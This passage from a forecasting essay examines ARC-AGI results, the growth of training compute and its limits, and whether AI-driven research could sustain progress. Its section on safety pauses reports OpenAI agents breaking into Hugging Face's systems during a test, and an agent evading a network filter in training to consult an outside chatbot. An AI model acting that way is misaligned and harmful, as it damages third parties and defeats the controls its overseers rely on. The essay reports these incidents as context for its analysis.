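The first two rows are strong evidence for Chollet. Over four years, pre-training runs grew much larger and the models improved enormously on ordinary benchmarks, but the ARC-AGI-1 score rose by only five points. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected ARC-AGI-1 to remain unsolved for decades.

Then o3 solved most of it within months. OpenAI had added reinforcement learning and long reasoning, and had trained the model on part of the public puzzle set. The extra inference compute in the fourth row added only 12 points, or about 5 for each tenfold increase, so most of the gain came from the new method. Chollet was right that larger pre-trained models wouldn't solve his puzzles by themselves, but anyone who took the low scores as proof that language models were a dead end was wrong.

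Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to 30% in four months. At the usual rate of growth, the compute used in the largest training runs rises only about 1.7-fold in that time, which can't plausibly explain the jump. Developers may have run more reinforcement learning on games or other interactive tasks after seeing their models do badly on the benchmark. They haven't published enough for outsiders to separate the effect of such training from the effect of a larger model.

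GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from the same model on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) attributes the difference to the harness, the software that passes each game to the model and manages what the model remembers. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare companies fairly, and 99.9% with a harness that had OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts. The harness therefore accounts for 37 points, more than Claude Opus 5's entire score in July, though it may also have let the model use its inference compute better.

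The standard score is better for comparing Astra with Claude Opus 5, and the higher score is better for judging whether any available AI system can solve the games. Someone who predicted in March that AI would fail at ARC-AGI-3 for years was wrong by either score. But neither score measures how much of the improvement came from training compute, and the foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

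## Can compute keep growing, and what happens to capability gains if it slows?

A benchmark score can jump 30 points in four months, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. Training compute grows more steadily, because developers have to buy chips, put up buildings and connect them to power. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the most compute-intensive models have used about five times more compute each year. Epoch AI puts annual growth for language models since 2020 at fourfold to sixfold, and lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run.

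The growth came from more chips, faster chips and longer runs. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, compares the roughly 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 that OpenAI was due to have in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Each new chip is about eight times as fast as the older ones. Epoch AI estimates that the length of training runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. The table shows these figures as yearly rates.

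| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total (logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 2.1× | 46% |
| Faster chips | 1.7× | 33% |
| Longer runs | 1.4× | 21% |

Multiplying these rates gives almost exactly fivefold growth. This is partly a coincidence, because the estimates cover different periods and the Abilene figure was a planned one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, which is only about 2.5-fold growth a year.

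Longer training runs will probably be the first source of compute growth to run out. Epoch AI thinks a run of more than about nine months makes little economic sense, and expects developers to reach that length around 2027. If nothing replaced that source, growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. The next table shows how much such differences matter. Its last column shows when a run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size Epoch AI once projected for 2030, starting from Grok 4 in July 2025.

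| Growth in training compute per year | Time for a hundredfold increase | A run reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 2.9 years | Spring 2029 |
| 3.6× | 3.6 years | Spring 2030 |
| 2.5× | 5.0 years | Early 2032 |
| 2× | 6.6 years | Early 2034 |

### The 2024 projection, checked in late 2026

The projection comes from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 study of whether electricity, chips, data or latency would stop the growth. Latency is the delay that builds up as chips exchange results and each training step waits for the one before. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. The jump in compute from GPT-4 would be about as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI expected power to become the tightest limit, followed by chip manufacturing.

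The study assumed that training compute would grow about fourfold a year. Starting from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, that rate gives about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, which is what Grok 4 used. So the projection was on track after a year.

The trend is harder to check now because OpenAI hasn't published the training compute for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Fourfold growth implies about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by that date. At the chip speed assumed earlier for Astra, 100,000 GPUs would have needed 11 months to do that much computation, while 300,000 would have needed less than four. Astra's training compute could be near that figure or well below it.

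Bengio and colleagues give two figures for the growth of training compute by 2030 and don't reconcile them. They write that it could grow 125-fold without hitting hard limits, and that it would grow about 3,000-fold if the current trend continued. These figures equal three and five years of fivefold annual growth. Epoch AI's figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP falls between them, at 400 times Grok 4's compute.

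### Chips and electricity

Chip production is growing more slowly than the compute used in training runs has. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips arrive in volume. Production of Google's TPU chips shows no such lull. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of its findings, the computing power of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

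When training runs grow faster than the world's supply of AI chips, each record run takes a larger share of that supply. xAI's Colossus 1 site, where Grok 4 was trained, had the equivalent of 200,000 Nvidia H100s in early 2025, according to Epoch AI. The world had more than 15 million by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Assuming supply grew 2.5-fold a year, I estimate that it was about 9.5 million in mid-2025, so Grok 4 used roughly 2% of it.

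If training runs grew fivefold a year without taking longer, the share of the world's AI chips that a run needs would double annually and reach about two-thirds by mid-2030. This looks impossible, since Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that a single company owns between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. Epoch AI's projected run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in mid-2030 would need only about 9%, so there still seem to be enough chips for it.

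Developers also need those chips to serve customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they could take a larger share. But Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A company that moves chips to training therefore gives up revenue it could have earned from customers.

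Counting operations per second may understate growth for some purposes. Generating text depends heavily on how fast a chip can read from memory and exchange data with other chips. On an index that includes both speeds, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This should help reinforcement learning more than pre-training, because reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate attempts.

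Electricity has been less of a constraint than the 2024 study suggested it might be. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, and Bengio and colleagues expect the largest runs of 2030 to need 4 to 16 gigawatts. Reaching that range in four years requires capacity to grow by 38% to 95% a year. Builders can complete a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less, according to Epoch AI (2025), and Bengio and colleagues think American plans can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts by linking sites in different regions.

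Local opposition is a newer problem. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026, according to a count by *The Economist* cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

Latency shouldn't limit the size of training runs this decade. Epoch AI estimated that the limit it imposes is between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP, at least 15 times its projection for 2030.

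### Money and construction time

The New Carlisle site cost about $35 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, and Epoch AI says the company's spending is growing fourfold a year. OpenAI's is growing threefold. If Anthropic's spending kept growing at that rate for four more years, it would reach about $10 trillion a year by late 2030. That won't happen, so growth in spending has to slow, though it may still be fast by normal standards.

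The companies that own most of the chips are close to spending all the cash they bring in. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw down savings to keep expanding.

OpenAI has argued that scaling pays for itself, because its compute and revenue have both roughly tripled each year. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Toby Ord doubts that the growth in compute caused the growth in revenue. Prediction error falls very slowly as compute rises, so it would be a strange coincidence if revenue rose in exact proportion to compute. He thinks revenue more likely determines how much compute OpenAI can afford. If so, a year of disappointing sales would soon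 slow the growth of compute.

Larger projects also take longer. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted that compute growth would soon slow. It expected investors to wait and see how one generation of products sold before paying for the next, with longer waits as projects got bigger. That same month, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argued that it was feasible for existing trends to continue until 2030. Both can be right, since developers may choose not to buy everything they could technically build, but people often quote the claim about feasibility as if it were a forecast.

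The predicted slowdown hadn't shown up at the largest sites by mid-2026. From August 2024 until then, the record for computing capacity at a single data centre doubled every seven months (about 3.3-fold a year). But companies decided on those sites a year or more earlier, so this growth is weak evidence about 2028.

### More compute than text

Bengio and colleagues estimate that there are about 10¹³ tokens of high-quality public text, and developers are already close to using all of it. Under Chinchilla's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens, or 80 times that stock. Training on the same text four times is almost as good as using fresh data, but that would only be enough for a run of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's.

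Images and video could supply far more tokens. Bengio and colleagues estimate up to 10¹⁵ for images and 10¹⁶ for video. But a video frame carries less meaning than a paragraph, and researchers still need better ways to train models on video. Synthetic data is another option where a program can check the answers, as in maths and coding. In other areas, errors in synthetic data may build up from one generation of models to the next.

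I think data is a bigger problem for the continuation claim than power. A power shortage would prevent a huge training run, but developers who were short of data could complete one and still get little from it, at least if they used the compute for ordinary pre-training.

### Pauses for safety

Safety concerns, rather than a shortage of chips, power or money, stopped some training in 2026. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, Axios reported in August. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

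In September an OpenAI agent got around a network filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause all other tool-use training of its most capable models.

These pauses hardly affected the growth of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, a two-week delay leaves a developer with about 6% less than it would otherwise have had, and data-centre construction can continue during the pause. But no extrapolation of technical trends predicted the pauses. *AI in 2030* came close by listing tight regulation and investor sentiment among the most likely reasons for a departure from trend, but these developers stopped voluntarily. If models become more dangerous as they improve, pauses may get longer, and forecasters should allow for that separately from hardware limits.

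### If compute slows, does software slow too?

Fivefold growth will probably end before 2030. What happens to capabilities then depends on whether software progress needs growing compute to continue.

Suppose training compute currently grows fivefold a year and software makes training three times as efficient each year, so effective compute grows 15-fold. If software progress is independent of compute, it will continue at threefold a year and soften any slowdown in compute growth. If it depends on compute for experiments, it will slow too. For the dependent case, the table uses a software growth rate proportional to that of compute. The pace of progress is how fast the logarithm of effective compute grows.

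| Growth in compute per year | Pace of progress if software is independent | Pace of progress if software depends on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 100% | 100% |
| 3× | 81% | 68% |
| 2× | 66% | 43% |
| None | 41% | 0% |

The gap between the two cases is even wider if software progress is faster. Anson Ho's best guess is 10× a year. At that rate, if compute only doubled annually, overall progress would continue at 77% of its current pace if software progress were independent of compute. If software progress depended on compute, the figure would remain 43%.

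Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out a version of the dependent case. They assume that a model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute, and that algorithms improve according to a standard economic model of research:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*A* is the efficiency of the algorithms, *E* is the compute spent on experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. As *A* rises, good ideas get harder to find, so the rate falls unless *E* rises too. The rate is constant only when *E*^λ and *A*^β grow equally fast, which means efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If the compute used for experiments and for training runs both grow in proportion to total research compute, halving the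 growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ mostly in compute. Time horizon rose roughly as compute to the power 0.45, so ten times the compute made it about 2.8 times as long. The relationship held fairly well over four orders of magnitude but flattened somewhat at the top. They had to estimate most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

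They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend would predict. For an 80% success rate, the delay was seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

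Including human researchers barely changes the result, since halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45%. Allowing for the levelling-off at the top has a much larger effect. It increases the delay in reaching week-long tasks at a 50% success rate from two years in the main forecast to seven.

Recent history doesn't fit strict proportionality between compute growth and capability growth very well. Whitfill and colleagues start by observing that compute and time horizons both grew at constant rates. But the ECI began rising almost twice as fast around April 2024, and none of the estimates of chip supply or spending shows a matching acceleration in compute. Reasoning models are the obvious explanation, so I think the dates from Whitfill and colleagues' model are probably too late.

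Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the best algorithms save much more compute at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate a more extreme dependence on scale by writing capability as min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of algorithms, *T* is training compute, and min takes the smaller of the two. In this model, once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up, so a laboratory could invent the ideal architecture and lack the compute to benefit from it.

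But they also suggest another explanation for the finding. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because large runs were what they had. If compute stopped growing, they would have good reason to look for methods that work well in small ones, as university laboratories already do. In that case, the historical record would overstate how much software progress depends on compute.

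### Ord's slowdown and the case against it

Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". In the February 2026 discussion, he said that adding more chips would boost AI progress about half as much in future as it had since 2020. He says he is neutral on whether scaling laws will hold. He argues instead that pre-training, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are all running out of cheap gains, though he thought developers could probably afford two more tenfold increases in reinforcement learning.

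If compute grows fivefold a year and software threefold, compute accounts for about 59% of progress. If compute's contribution halved while software kept improving at the same rate, progress would slow by about 30%.

He expected only a small slowdown in 2026, so the ECI's steady rise that year isn't evidence against his view. He also warned that benchmarks might not register the problem. Companies train hardest on tasks with checkable answers, and a test that ignores cost won't show that each gain is getting more expensive. He accepts that a new way of using compute could arrive in time, as reasoning did, but thinks forecasters shouldn't count on it.

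The most serious objection to his forecast is that AI systems may soon do much of the research themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work by AI grew 100-fold in six months. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Both companies were assessing their own products. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough note, argues that there is a good chance such systems could accelerate progress even without more hardware. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* disputes this, mainly because experiments need compute and models need real-world data.

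Cunningham and colleagues tried to put numbers on this. They ask when better AI would speed up research enough for progress to accelerate with no growth in compute or staff. The answer depends on multiplying three quantities:

- how much algorithmic efficiency grows for each increase in research effort, which they put at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year;
- how much each extra ECI point adds to research effort, which nobody has measured well;
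- how many ECI points come from a given increase in efficiency, which they put at 6.5 for each unit of its natural logarithm.

Progress feeds on itself if the product is above 1, which would require each ECI point to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released early in 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold speed-up. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high. A gain of 15% a point would have required a more than ninefold speed-up.

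At 9%, the product is about 0.56. In the long run, an initial 1% gain in efficiency would lead to another 0.56%, then 0.31%, and so on, bringing the total to about 2.3%. This extra gain is large and might well hide a slowdown in compute for a few years, but progress would still fade without continued growth in compute or staff. The figure is also an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful to researchers, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold.

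METR tested whether AI agents keep finding improvements as spending on them rises. In the experiment, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found the first improvements more cheaply than human contributors, but gained almost nothing more once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors were still making progress at about $2,500 per 1% of extra speed.
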